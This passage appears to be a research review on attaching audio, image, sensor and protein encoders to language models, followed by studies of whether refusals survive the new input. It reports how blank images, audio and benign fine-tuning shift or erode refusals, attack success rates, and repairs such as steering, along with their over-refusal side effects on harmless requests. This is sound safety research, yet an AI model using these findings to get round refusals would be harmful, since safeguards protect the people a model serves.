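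Even with the encoder, training first got stuck, and the team's explanation could apply to other grafts. The backbone uses attention to decide how much weight to give each position in the prompt. Write $u_t$ for the connector's vector at audio position $t$ and $\alpha_t$ for the attention it receives. The training signal that reaches this vector is roughly

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_t} \sim \alpha_t\, W_V^{\top} \delta_t,$$

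where $W_V$ is a matrix inside the attention layer and $\delta_t$ is the error passed back to it. At the start $u_t$ is noise, so the model learns to ignore it and $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero. The connector then gets almost no signal that could make $u_t$ worth attending to. Khurdula and colleagues escaped by adding a loss that bypasses attention and requires the audio vectors themselves to predict the transcript. Baseten's plateaus must have had another cause, at least in part, because there the connector was already conveying information before the loss dropped.

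### Sounds without a transcript

Sounds such as a dog barking or a piano piece have no transcript, but they can be described in a caption. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is All You Need*, used captions the way Ultravox uses transcripts. They gave each caption to a frozen language model without any question or instruction, and trained only the connector so that the model would respond the same way to the sound itself.

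The instructions are missing on purpose. A connector trained on questions and answers can learn to push the backbone towards the style of those answers, as Baseten's did when it suppressed reasoning. The team argues that a connector trained without instructions will work with any of them. This is true if the match is exact. Write $h$ for the sound's vectors and $c$ for the caption. If every possible continuation is equally likely after $h$ and after $c$, then for any instruction $q$ and answer $y$

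$$p(y \mid h, q) = \frac{p(q, y \mid h)}{p(q \mid h)} = \frac{p(q, y \mid c)}{p(q \mid c)} = p(y \mid c, q),$$

because an instruction is just one more possible continuation. Real training only brings the two roughly together, and only on typical responses, which seldom contain an instruction. So the argument makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works.

The results are good for the price. With Qwen2.5-7B as the backbone and 1,600 hours of audio, the better of two versions scored 66.3% on MMAU, a test of questions about speech, music and other sounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.4%, and Audio Flamingo 3, an open model trained on 34 times as much audio, scored 72.4%. A version with a Whisper encoder and a 31.2-million-parameter connector scored 72.6% on following instructions, while the next best open audio model in the comparison scored 61.3%. Training took about 46 hours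 on eight A100s, which would cost roughly $1,050 at the rate the developer of *gpt-oss-vl-exp* paid.

Speech was the weak point, with the Whisper version answering 60.1% of MMAU's speech questions correctly, against 73.7% for the best open model. Training the connector further on questions about speech raised its score on a smaller set of speech questions by 5.1 points, but lowered its scores by 4.8 points on other sounds and 4.2 on music. Using ten times as many captioned recordings made no clear difference to MMAU scores with any of the four encoders tested.

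Which model wrote the training responses mattered more. When Zhou and colleagues trained a connector for Qwen3-8B, it scored 54.7% with responses from the older Qwen2.5-7B and 60.6% with responses from Qwen3-8B itself. This supports Baseten's guess that a connector performs worse when it is trained on descriptions written by another model.

The encoder comparison is harder to reconcile with earlier evidence. The Qwen2.5-Omni sound encoder clearly beat a specialist one in Tonmoy and colleagues' search system. Here it averaged only 55.1%, while an encoder trained only to label sounds averaged 68.2%, even though the backbone was also a Qwen model. Prior training with a language model evidently does not guarantee a good fit, and encoder size may explain more of the earlier result than it seemed to.

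How hard it is to add a new type of input to a language model seems to depend mainly on whether the builder has a good open encoder, enough examples that pair the signal with words, and a backbone that already knows the subject. Speech has all three. Whisper provides a free encoder, public collections hold thousands of hours of transcribed speech, and any good language model can answer a question once it has the words. For sound in general, encoders that handle speech, music and noise equally well are scarce.

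### Satellite images and data about places

Many satellites carry multispectral cameras, which measure infrared as well as visible light, or radar, which works through cloud. In *Lightweight Adaptation of General-Purpose VLMs for Multispectral and SAR Image Understanding*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) turned each set of measurements into six ordinary-looking pictures and gave them to Qwen3-VL. The model already takes images, so they didn't build a new component for these signals. They named each picture in the prompt, because bright red means visible light in one and dense vegetation in another.

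Training LoRA inserts of 51 million parameters on 12,900 examples raised the model's F1 score for identifying six types of land cover from 0.59 to 0.85. (F1 accounts for both missed and false labels, and 1 is perfect.) TerraFM, a specialist encoder that takes the raw measurements, reached 0.84 with only one trained layer on top. So converting the measurements to pictures seems to lose little that matters for this task, but a user who wants only labels doesn't need a language model. *Earth-OneVision* (2026) also feeds in multispectral bands as false-colour pictures. If the backbone already accepts images, this is simpler than adding another encoder.

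A text-only backbone doesn't offer that shortcut. *GPT-OSS Vision* tried to attach RemoteCLIP, an encoder for satellite pictures, to a frozen gpt-oss-20b through a Q-Former with 32 queries. Training was unstable, the connector overfitted to its satellite images, and the project ended without a usable model. *GPT-OSS Vision* attributes the failure to a fundamental limit on training only a connector for models above 10 billion parameters, but Baseten's and autotrust's grafts show that no such limit exists. The cause may be a simpler fault. In the project's description, the connector produces vectors of 2,048 numbers, but gpt-oss-20b takes vectors of 2,880, so either the description or the build is wrong.

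Open encoders for satellite data are available, and language models contain knowledge of forests and wetlands. But text descriptions are missing, since most collections supply only labels. Liu and colleagues had to write training explanations for their model, using lists of approved phrases for each type of land.

Google found a different kind of data about places easier to add to a language model. *Enabling Intrinsic Reasoning over Dense Geospatial Embeddings with DFR-Gemma* (Zhang, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) starts with an encoder that summarises a US postcode or county in 330 numbers, based on search trends, how busy places are, weather and local businesses. A connector turns each summary into four vectors for a frozen Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. The team had the raw data behind the summaries, so it could automatically generate questions with known answers, and 6,000 training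 examples were enough.

On questions about a single place, the graft was right 79% of the time. Gemma scored 70% when given a description of the raw data in words, and LightGBM, a standard statistical method with no language model, scored 81%. The graft beat both on questions that compared several places, scoring 72% against 46% for Gemma with descriptions and 39% for LightGBM. With a Qwen model as the backbone, the gain over descriptions was only five points, so some of the advantage may be specific to Gemma. An outsider with the summaries but not the raw data would struggle to write the training questions.

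### Medical images and body-worn sensors

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDGPT-OSS*, found that medical images did not require a specialist encoder. They compared four encoders on gpt-oss-20b, and the general-purpose CLIP did better than two adapted to medicine. The final system correctly answered 49.2% of the image questions in MedXQA, a hard medical test, compared with 34.4% for the next best open medical model. On SLAKE, a set of questions about scans and X-rays, it came second with 71.5%. It works only with 2D images, so it can't process a CT scan as a volume, and the researchers warn that its reports may invent or omit findings.

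Only the first training stage left gpt-oss unchanged. It used 939,000 captioned pictures and took about 8 of the 335 hours of training. The team then trained the whole model on about 19 million examples and again on 7 million. Although the dataset is large, it has little text that a doctor wrote about a particular patient's image. Under 1% of the 19 million examples came from the chest X-ray collection with radiologists' reports, and nearly all the rest came from one large set of pictures with enriched captions.

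The shortage is more basic for body-worn sensors. In *MotionTeller*, Zhang, Pillai and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could describe a person's day from a wrist-worn movement sensor, but found no public dataset that paired such recordings with text, so they had GPT-4o write the descriptions. A frozen encoder, pretrained on recordings from over 29,000 people, turned each day's 1,440 minutes of data into 80 vectors, and a connector passed these to a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

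MotionTeller's summaries had a word-overlap score of 0.72 with GPT-4o's reference descriptions, compared with 0.65 for summaries GPT-4o wrote from the raw minute-by-minute numbers. But GPT-4o had written the references from 24 hourly averages, so training never rewarded the connector for conveying anything shorter than an hour, such as a brief waking at night, and the test couldn't detect whether it did. Two members of the project judged 30 of GPT-4o's descriptions and found them accurate, but this doesn't show that the descriptions are detailed. A caption pipeline that computes the hourly averages and puts them in the prompt would probably produce equally good summaries.

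*OpenTSLM* (2025) has a better test, because its recordings come with known answers. It adds time series to small Llama and Gemma models, either as vectors in the prompt, with LoRA inserts in the backbone, or through cross-attention layers, with the backbone frozen. Each encoder normalises its signal, which removes the scale, so the prompt gives the original average and spread in words. The best versions scored 69.9% at identifying sleep stages from brain recordings and 67.6% at recognising activities such as walking or cycling.

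Models fine-tuned to take the same measurements as written numbers scored 9.1% on sleep and 60.4% on activities. With a score that low on sleep, the written-number method must have failed entirely there, so the encoder's gain of about seven points on activities is a better measure of what it adds. Compared with an encoder trained from scratch, a large ready-made time-series encoder did slightly better on activities and slightly worse on sleep. No encoder yet seems to work as well for body sensors as Whisper does for speech.

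GPT-4o wrote the training explanations here too, after seeing a plot and the correct answer. The explanations may therefore give plausible reasons for a known answer rather than show how to reach it. *SensorLM* (2025) states that such models need both a large, diverse collection of sensor data and captions for it. Device makers are in a much better position than outsiders to collect that data, and *SensorLM* used recordings from Fitbit and Pixel Watch users.

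### Proteins and DNA

Biology has excellent open encoders. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) uses linear connectors to join frozen encoders for DNA, RNA and proteins to text models. The text models cannot interpret a sequence on their own. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a protein's sequence as letters and asked what the protein does, and the model scored 0.11 out of a possible 1.

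Their own system, RumiFold, attaches the protein encoder ESM-C to the same model and adds LoRA inserts with about 700 million parameters. They first trained it to predict how a protein folds, and then to answer questions about the structure it had predicted. After further training on protein function, it scored 0.683, compared with 0.666 for the specialist system GO-GPT v2 and 0.638 for a version of RumiFold trained without the folding stage. On proteins less than 50% identical to any in the training set, RumiFold and GO-GPT v2 scored about the same, at 0.508 and 0.511. RumiFold's lead over GO-GPT v2 therefore comes from proteins with close relatives in the training data, although the folding stage also helped with unfamiliar proteins.

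A graft can score well without making much use of its new input. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) tested BioReason, which predicts a disease from a genetic change. Its inputs are vectors from the DNA encoder Evo 2 and text that names the gene and the processes the gene takes part in. When they shuffled the DNA, accuracy stayed at 84.7%. When they combined the DNA from one case with the text from another, BioReason's answer matched the text 97.9% of the time. A simple classifier could predict the disease from Evo 2's vectors, so the information was available, but the language model made little use of it.

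Other grafted models passed the same kind of test. ChatNT, which can get its answers only from the DNA, saw its score on one yes-or-no task fall from 98.8% to 50.2%, about chance level, when the sequence was shuffled. Prot2Text-V2, which describes proteins, followed the sequence rather than a conflicting protein name in 97.0% of cases. These models probably differ from BioReason because training rewards a right answer however the model reaches it. BioReason could get most of its answers from the text, so the DNA could add little.

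More training of the usual kind didn't fix this. Across 42 versions of BioReason, higher accuracy did not mean that the DNA contributed more. Fang and colleagues then trained BioReason to name the altered DNA letters as well. Shuffling now cut its accuracy by 55 percentage points on the letters but by only 2 on the disease. A backbone's knowledge of the subject can therefore be a drawback as well as a help, since the model may be able to answer without the new input. In this family, the main shortage is of training examples that can't be solved from the accompanying text.

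Dual use is also most concerning in biology, because knowledge of how proteins and viruses work can help people design weapons as well as medicines. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines the open version of ESM3, a protein model that also serves as an encoder in such grafts, because it is the easiest version for a malicious user to copy and run. Some developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of training, but Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that others can in some cases restore the missing knowledge quickly. These downloadable models already have specialist abilities, and a graft could let people who lack the training to run the models use those abilities through plain language. This would only work if the graft used the encoder's output, which BioReason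 mostly does not.

### Backbone changes and new outputs

Developers tend to change the backbone more, and use more computing time, as the signal gets further from language. The processor-hours below are calculated from each team's reported training times. Because the processors differ in speed, only large differences mean much.

| System | Input | Backbone | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, version 0.4 | Speech | Frozen | 16–24 (H100) |
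| Zhou and colleagues | Sound in general | Frozen | About 370 (A100) |
| MotionTeller | Wrist movement | Frozen | Over 45 (L4) |
| MEDGPT-OSS | Medical images | Fully trained | About 2,700 (B200) |
| RumiFold | Proteins | LoRA, 700M parameters | About 4,000 (A100), plus 960 (H100) for each final task |

MotionTeller needed little training, partly because its task is limited. The medical and protein systems needed far more, and that training changed their backbones, the models that OpenAI and Alibaba had released. Lu and colleagues tried to limit the side effects by mixing in 823,000 ordinary conversations and training the model to answer them as the original Qwen would. Even if that works well for everyday requests, it doesn't show that the model has kept every behaviour the developer tested.

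All these connectors add an input, but the backbone still produces only text. Ultravox, for example, accepts speech but replies in text. Fixie AI plans to train it to produce speech tokens, which a separate component would turn into sound. To predict structures, RumiFold needed an output layer of about 45,000 parameters that turns the backbone's final state into a position and an orientation for each amino acid. This tiny layer worked only because the team had trained the backbone on about 1.6 million known or predicted structures. Generating pictures or moving a robot arm also requires an output component and examples of the right output. A speech graft alone therefore can't imitate anyone's voice, and a protein graft that only describes sequences can't design new ones as ESM3 can.

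## Whether refusals survive the new input

A developer's refusal tests cover one set of weights and one kind of input. If someone adds vision or audio input without changing the weights, the test results still apply to text-only prompts. But a picture or recording gives the model vectors that were not in its safety training. If the weights are also fine-tuned, the model may answer even typed requests that it originally refused.

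### Typed requests to a frozen backbone

When a prompt has no image, a graft with a frozen backbone doesn't use its connector, so it computes the same function as the original model, $f_\theta(t_1, \dots, t_{l-1})$. Every next token has the same probability as before, including the "I'm sorry" that often opens a refusal, so the developer's refusal results, good or bad, still apply. This is also true of umans-ai's DeepSeek graft, whose extra layers switch on only for requests with an image.

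The guarantee applies only when the backbone and its input are both unchanged. Some people run GLM-5.2 grafts that have been compressed or had sub-networks removed, which alters the backbone's arithmetic regardless of whether vision is added. A different chat template or system prompt changes the input. A typed message also counts as text alone only if the conversation contains no pictures. If a user uploads a photograph at the start, its vectors stay in the prompt and can affect every later answer.

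### The same content as text and as a picture

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compared how models respond to harmful content in words and in pictures. They collected 20,531 pictures in seven categories, including guns, blood and pornography, and had another model write a caption for each. They then told each model to describe the harmful content and measured the share of responses that contained nothing toxic.

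One of the models was InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2 that also keeps its language model frozen. It passed 39.3% of the time when given captions about guns, almost exactly as often as its backbone did alone, but 0.8% of the time when given the pictures. BLIP-2 passed between 0% and 1.2% of the time on pictures in every category.

The test is a poor measure of danger. Its categories include alcohol and cigarettes, and describing someone smoking doesn't help anyone do harm. Both systems used Vicuna as the backbone, which already refused fairly few requests, and the presence of a gun may be clearer from a caption than from the image vectors. But the result shows that a frozen backbone can respond very differently to the same content when it arrives through a connector than when it arrives as text.

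Adding a picture can also change how a model responds to a harmful typed request. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used 1,110 harmful requests that a model can answer without the accompanying picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of them with the picture and 1.9% without it. With a blank image, the figure was 56.9%, so the content of the pictures can't explain most of the difference. On another set of requests the gap was smaller, at 21.5% with a picture and 12.7% without. Liu and colleagues used the same weights throughout, so the change came from adding the image, not from the earlier tuning of LLaVA's backbone by its developers.

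### What a blank image does to refusals

A model that refuses fewer harmful requests may have become worse at recognising harm, or it may have become more willing to answer everything. A test that contains only harmful requests can't distinguish the two. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. None of the requests mentions an image. The team sent each one with and without a plain white picture to 17 open-weight models, and tested five of these both with and without reasoning, giving 22 settings. Another open-weight model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

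Write $H$ for the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ for the share of harmless ones. (The team adds half a refusal to each count and one to each total, which avoids infinite values when a model refuses everything or nothing.) The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

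The value $d'$ measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal threshold, $c$, is lower for a model that refuses more of both. The effect of the image is

$$\Delta = -(c_{\text{image}} - c_{\text{text}}),$$

which is positive if the image makes the model stricter.

With Qwen3-VL-2B, the blank image raised refusals of harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1% and of harmful ones from 90.1% to 96.8%. The threshold $c$ fell from about −0.52 to about −1.24, a shift of 0.73 toward refusing. One version of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused less often with the image. Its refusals of harmless requests fell from 20.9% to 4.8% and of harmful ones from 61.8% to 29.3%, a shift of 0.85 toward answering. Its $d'$, which measures how well it separates harmful from harmless requests, changed by only 0.01, so it told them apart as well as before but answered far more of both.

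The shift was clear in 17 of the 22 settings, of which 10 became stricter and 7 looser. In 14 settings, the refusal rates for both kinds of request changed clearly, and the two rates moved in the same direction each time. A second judge model agreed with the first on 95.3% of the answers and on the direction of every shift that both found clear.

An everyday photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image in most settings. Changing the blank image's size never reversed the direction of a clear shift. A test with neutral text of the same length as the image showed that a longer prompt was not enough to cause the effect in 11 of 15 settings. In the other four, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the image from that of the added length.

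Closely related models often shifted in opposite directions. Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter in its ordinary edition (+0.52) and looser in its reasoning edition (−0.54). Two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different training data shifted by +0.48 and −0.85. GLM-4.6V-Flash, a multimodal model from Z.ai, showed no clear shift with reasoning off, but with reasoning on, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 77.1% to 60.7%. A builder therefore can't predict the direction of the shift from the model family or the encoder. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for these differences.

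In most of the models, the image came after the request in the prompt, too late to change how the model processed the request itself. Refusals still shifted clearly in 14 of these 19 settings. In MiMo-VL-7B-RL, adding the image lowered refusals of harmful requests from 93.9% to 67.9%. When the team stopped all positions after the image from drawing on it, refusals rose to 96.0%. In that model at least, the image seems to act on the final decision to refuse or answer.

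All 17 were finished multimodal models whose developers had trained them to use images. A graft's frozen backbone has had no such training, so an image could shift its threshold by more or less than in these models, and in either direction. The study shows that a refusal rate measured on text can't substitute for one measured with an image attached, even in models built for images. The same is probably true of grafts.

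Training the connector may also make a grafted model less likely to refuse. A builder usually trains it only on questions that have an answer, so nothing in the data rewards vectors that let the model refuse. Baseten's connector learned from short answers to produce vectors that stopped GLM-5.2 from reasoning. None of the studies here tested whether a connector could learn to reduce refusals in the same way.

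Zhang and colleagues counted refusals but did not grade the answers. A model that stops refusing may still give a vague or useless reply, so the fall in refusals is an upper limit on the rise in harmful help.

### Refusals of spoken requests

Some speech models still refuse most harmful requests. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) tested five models on 588 harmful requests taken from standard text benchmarks and read aloud by a synthetic voice.

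| Model | Language model inside | Harmful spoken requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-7B | 100% |
| DeSTA2.5 | Llama 3.1 8B, frozen | 87% |
| Ultravox 0.4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B, frozen | 83% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 68% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | Ministral | 60% |

The two models with frozen backbones are the closest to a graft, and they refused 87% and 83% of the spoken requests. Those results are far better than BLIP-2's with pictures, though the tests were very different. DeSTA2.5 is less informative than Ultravox because it also receives a written transcript of the speech, so its backbone can refuse the words as ordinary text. Ultravox gets no transcript, but its transcript-based training may well have preserved the refusals. Foo and Lee don't report how often Llama refuses the same requests in writing, so these figures don't show how many refusals were lost.

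Foo and Lee mainly wanted to know which part of a speech model its refusals depend on. They measured how strongly each model leaned towards refusing from its scores for the first word of the answer:

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the score for token $t$, $\mathcal{R}$ is a list of words that begin refusals, such as "Sorry", and $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of words that begin helpful answers, such as "Sure". At several points in each model, the researchers found the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests, cancelled it, and measured how much $G$ fell.

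In Qwen2.5-Omni, this lowered $G$ by 7.10 at layer 16 of the language model but by only 0.013 at the connector. A direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect of one computed from speech. In all five models the largest effects were in the middle or late layers of the language model. The refusals therefore seem to depend on what the language model learned from text. This fits the blank-image results, which also suggest a late decision.

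Models built on the same language model can refuse requests at different rates. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 both use Qwen2.5-7B, yet one refused every request and the other refused about two thirds. The later training or the audio components must account for the difference.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Only the harmless requests followed templates, so part of the effect may reflect wording. With more natural harmless requests, the fall at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. A change in the first word also doesn't always change the answer. In DeSTA2.5, $G$ fell by about 6, but none of the refusals turned into a harmful answer. All the speech was synthetic. Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral failed Foo and Lee's minimum standard for safe behaviour, and a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, refused so rarely that they left it out. The rates in the table therefore make speech models as a group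 look somewhat safer than they are.

### When the builder tunes the backbone

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, showed that harmless training data can undo refusals of typed requests. They started from LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a 2023 Meta model with strong refusal training. After removing every example whose text or picture a safety filter flagged, they trained the whole language model on the rest of LLaVA's training data. Its attack success rate on text rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while its other text abilities hardly changed. On tests with images the rate was 96.2%, which has no earlier figure for comparison because the original model could not take images.

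Judging by the published scores, nearly nine tenths of the text average comes from WildJailbreak, a test set that includes requests worded to get around refusals. The rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak and from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, the other test. Both increases are large, but refusals of plainly worded requests probably declined less than the average suggests.

This is an old result on an old model, and later work suggests that the damage varies. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the tuned models LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat did almost as well on harmful text as their original backbones, differing by less than three percentage points. Those tests asked for descriptions of harmful content, which may test refusals less severely than WildJailbreak does. Iskandar and colleagues found similar variation in general text ability, which LoRA training ruined in Llama but harmed much less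 in Qwen.

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found the same kind of damage in models that already accept audio (*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, April 2026). They trained LoRA adapters in three such models on harmless spoken questions and answers, with the audio encoders frozen. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 4.62% to 87.12%.

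The 87.12% rate came from training on the quarter of the data closest in meaning to harmful requests, which the researchers had selected deliberately. When they used a random quarter instead, the rate rose only to 5.38%. A random half lowered it to 2.88%, and a random three quarters raised it to 32.69%, so the results are erratic. Audio Flamingo 3, also trained on random data, rose from 7.69% to between 14% and 25%. On a second safety test, the model that scored 87.12% went from 14.16% to only 26.30%. A builder using ordinary data should expect much less damage than in the worst case, but some damage is still possible.

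The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on written transcripts of the selected recordings lowered its rate to 2.12%, while training on the recordings themselves raised it to 20.19%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on transcripts (16.35%) than on recordings (9.42%). Testing a tuning recipe on one model therefore reveals little about how it will affect another.

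### Three explanations

Researchers have explained these changes in three ways. Some say image vectors lie outside the region that safety training covered. Others say tuning alters the weights that refusals depend on. Zhang and colleagues describe a shifted threshold. The explanations are compatible, and each fits some of the evidence better than the others do.

Xu and colleagues argue that refusals weaken because the image vectors are unfamiliar to the backbone. They compared the backbone's internal states for a picture and its caption, and found them far less alike than their shared meaning would suggest, especially in the layers where the model begins to react to harmful text. When they added the caption's average state to the picture's states, the models resisted harmful pictures much more often. This supports the idea that the backbone fails to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form. It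 can't explain the blank-image results, where the harm is in the typed request and the picture contains nothing to recognise.

Liu and colleagues extend the argument to typed requests. In their three models, the internal states with an image formed a separate cluster from those without one, and they infer that the image moves the model away from the region where its safety training works. But this shift doesn't necessarily reduce refusals. In ten of Zhang and colleagues' settings, adding an image made the model stricter, which Liu and colleagues' account would not predict without a further assumption about the direction of the shift.

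A little algebra can supply that assumption. Let $h$ be the backbone's internal state just before it answers a typed request, $s$ the change that the image makes to it, and $\hat{r}$ the direction along which refusals differ from answers. The lean towards refusal with the image present is then

$$\hat{r} \cdot (h + s) = \hat{r} \cdot h + \hat{r} \cdot s.$$

If $\hat{r} \cdot s$ is about the same for every request, the image moves harmful and harmless requests by about the same amount. Their order doesn't change, but the model refuses more or fewer of them, depending on the sign of $\hat{r} \cdot s$, as if its refusal threshold had shifted.

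Zhang and colleagues tested how a blank image affects refusals in Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding the image raised refusals from 44 to 81 out of 100 harmless requests. When they left the image out and added only its average effect on the last position before the answer, the model refused 65. A random change of the same size had no clear effect. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) reports a similar effect in a small Gemma 3 model, where pictures moved the internal state strongly towards refusal whether or not their content was safe. A larger Gemma 3 model was among the ten stricter settings in the blank-image study.

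A single direction doesn't fully explain the change in refusals, though. In Kimi-VL and one version of LLaVA, refusals rose with the image but the measured refusal signal hardly moved, so the image must be affecting those models in some way the signal doesn't capture.

Altered weights can affect refusals only when someone has tuned the backbone. Lee and colleagues compared the internal states of LLaMA-2 Chat before and after vision training and found that they differed considerably in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusals. Freezing those layers during training reduced the damage. Freezing layers 15 to 31 helped less, although they had changed more. Freezing helped mostly on text and much less on images, which is consistent with images posing a separate problem that intact weights don't solve.

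Roh and colleagues found that the refusal signal in the late layers of their audio models collapsed after tuning. They conclude that the models still detect harm but no longer act on it. The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is weak, because the original model had answered only one of the 520 harmful requests used to define the signal.

Vision training may itself mostly shift the model's threshold for refusing. LLaMA-2 Chat refused 68.0% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful before vision training, and 19.6% afterwards. If every harmful request without a harmful answer counts as refused, Zhang and colleagues' formulas give a shift of −1.35, larger than any they found with a blank image. The model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, measured by $d'$, barely changes, from 0.79 to 0.75. The calculation is rough, since the harmful and harmless questions came from different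 tests with different judges, but it suggests that the tuned model had become much more willing to answer in general without losing that ability.

### Repairs and their side effects

The table lists some of the repairs researchers have tried. "Steering" means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs, to push it towards refusal. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this vector from the effect of a written refusal sentence on that state. D'Incà and colleagues compute theirs from typed requests that the model refused and others that it answered.

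| Repair | Model | Effect on harmful input | Side effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tuning after vision training | LLaMA-2 Chat with vision | Attack success on text 54.4% → 0.7%, on images 96.2% → 0.7% | Refusals of harmless questions 19.6% → 73.2% | Lee and colleagues |
| Safety examples mixed into vision training | LLaMA-2 Chat with vision | Text 54.4% → 44.8%, images 96.2% → 3.1% | Refusals of harmless questions 19.6% → 21.2% | Lee and colleagues |
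| Removing the image's effect on the state, computed for each request | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe answers 61.5% → 3.2% | About two points lower on two vision tests | Liu and colleagues |
| Text-derived steering | Qwen3-VL 8B | Refusals of unsafe pictures 14.2% → 78.5% | Refusals of safe pictures 0.1% → 2.2% | D'Incà and colleagues |
| Text-derived steering | InternVL 3.5 8B | Refusals of unsafe pictures 11.2% → 70.4% | Refusals of safe pictures 0.5% → 10.3% | D'Incà and colleagues |
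| Text-derived steering | Qwen3.5 9B | Refusals of unsafe pictures 22.9% → 51.1% | MMMU score 50.8% → 38.2% | D'Incà and colleagues |
| Text-derived steering | Qwen2-Audio | Attack success 51.6% → 10.8% | No clear loss on general audio tasks | Lin and colleagues |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | Qwen2-Audio | Attack success 51.6% → 12.0% | Refusals of harmless requests 21.6% → 63.6% | Lin and colleagues |

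Safety tuning after vision training had the strongest effect, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless questions. The original LLaMA-2 Chat refused 68.0%, so the tuning mostly restored the original model's overcaution. It also cut the average score on three vision tests from 64.3% to about 42%. Almost all of that fall came from a single test, where the score dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%. A score that low suggests that the model was refusing or using the wrong answer format, not that it could no longer interpret images. Mixing the safety examples into the vision training avoided these side effects but did little to improve safety on text prompts.

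Lee and colleagues' preferred repair is weight merging. They took the safety-tuned model and another version trained further on conversations about images, and averaged their weights:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{vision}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the merged model had attack success rates similar to the safety-tuned model's and kept most of the other model's vision ability. Averaging the weights needs no further training. But the team chose 0.4 using the same safety and vision tests, so the balance may be less favourable elsewhere. Merging also requires two tuned versions of one backbone, so it isn't an option for a builder who has kept the backbone frozen and has only the original weights.

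Xu and colleagues instead changed the vision training so that the backbone's internal states for a picture would resemble those for its caption. With Mistral 7B as the backbone, the average pass rate on harmful pictures was 21%, compared with under 1% for LLaVA-1.6 on the same backbone and 34% for the backbone alone on captions. This recovered over half of the backbone's original resistance without any safety training on pictures, and performance on ordinary vision tasks did not suffer. But the method involved training the whole language model, so the developer's text results can't be assumed to apply to the new model.

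For a frozen graft, changes made while the model runs look more suitable, because they leave the weights alone and a builder can apply them only when an image or sound is present. Liu and colleagues' correction estimates the state that the model would have without the distorting effect of an image:

$$h^{*} = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}}).$$

The three states on the right of the formula come from the request with its real image, with no image and with a meaningless one. The version in the table computes the difference for each request, which takes two extra passes through the model. A faster version computes it once for a whole dataset and left 5.4% of answers unsafe. The formula pushes the state back towards text whichever way the image moved it, so it should also reduce refusals of harmless requests in a model that has become stricter. Liu and colleagues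 tested only models that had become looser.

Text-derived steering works on many models, but the resulting performance loss is hard to predict. Qwen3-VL lost little, while Qwen3.5 lost a quarter of its MMMU score. D'Incà and colleagues first subtract the average effect of plain coloured images, since pictures of any kind can push the model's internal state towards refusal. Without this step, Molmo2, which they also tested, refused 99.2% of safe pictures. Their main test asks models to describe unsafe pictures, so it has the same weakness as Xu and colleagues' test. On a separate test that pairs unsafe videos with harmless-looking questions, steering raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL's only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

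The steering vector has to come from text. When Lin and colleagues computed one from the difference between spoken requests that Qwen2-Audio had refused and ones it had answered, attack success rose from 51.6% to 90.8%. The text-derived vector lowered it to 10.8%. To check for excessive refusals, they paired each harmful request with a harmless one in similar words and averaged the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered:

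$$\text{BRR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{RR}_{\text{harm}} + (1 - \text{RR}_{\text{safe}})\big].$$

A model that refuses every request, or none, scores 50% on this measure. Steering raised Qwen2-Audio's score from 70.2% to 80.0%, while the safety instruction lowered it to 63.2% because most of the extra refusals were of harmless requests.

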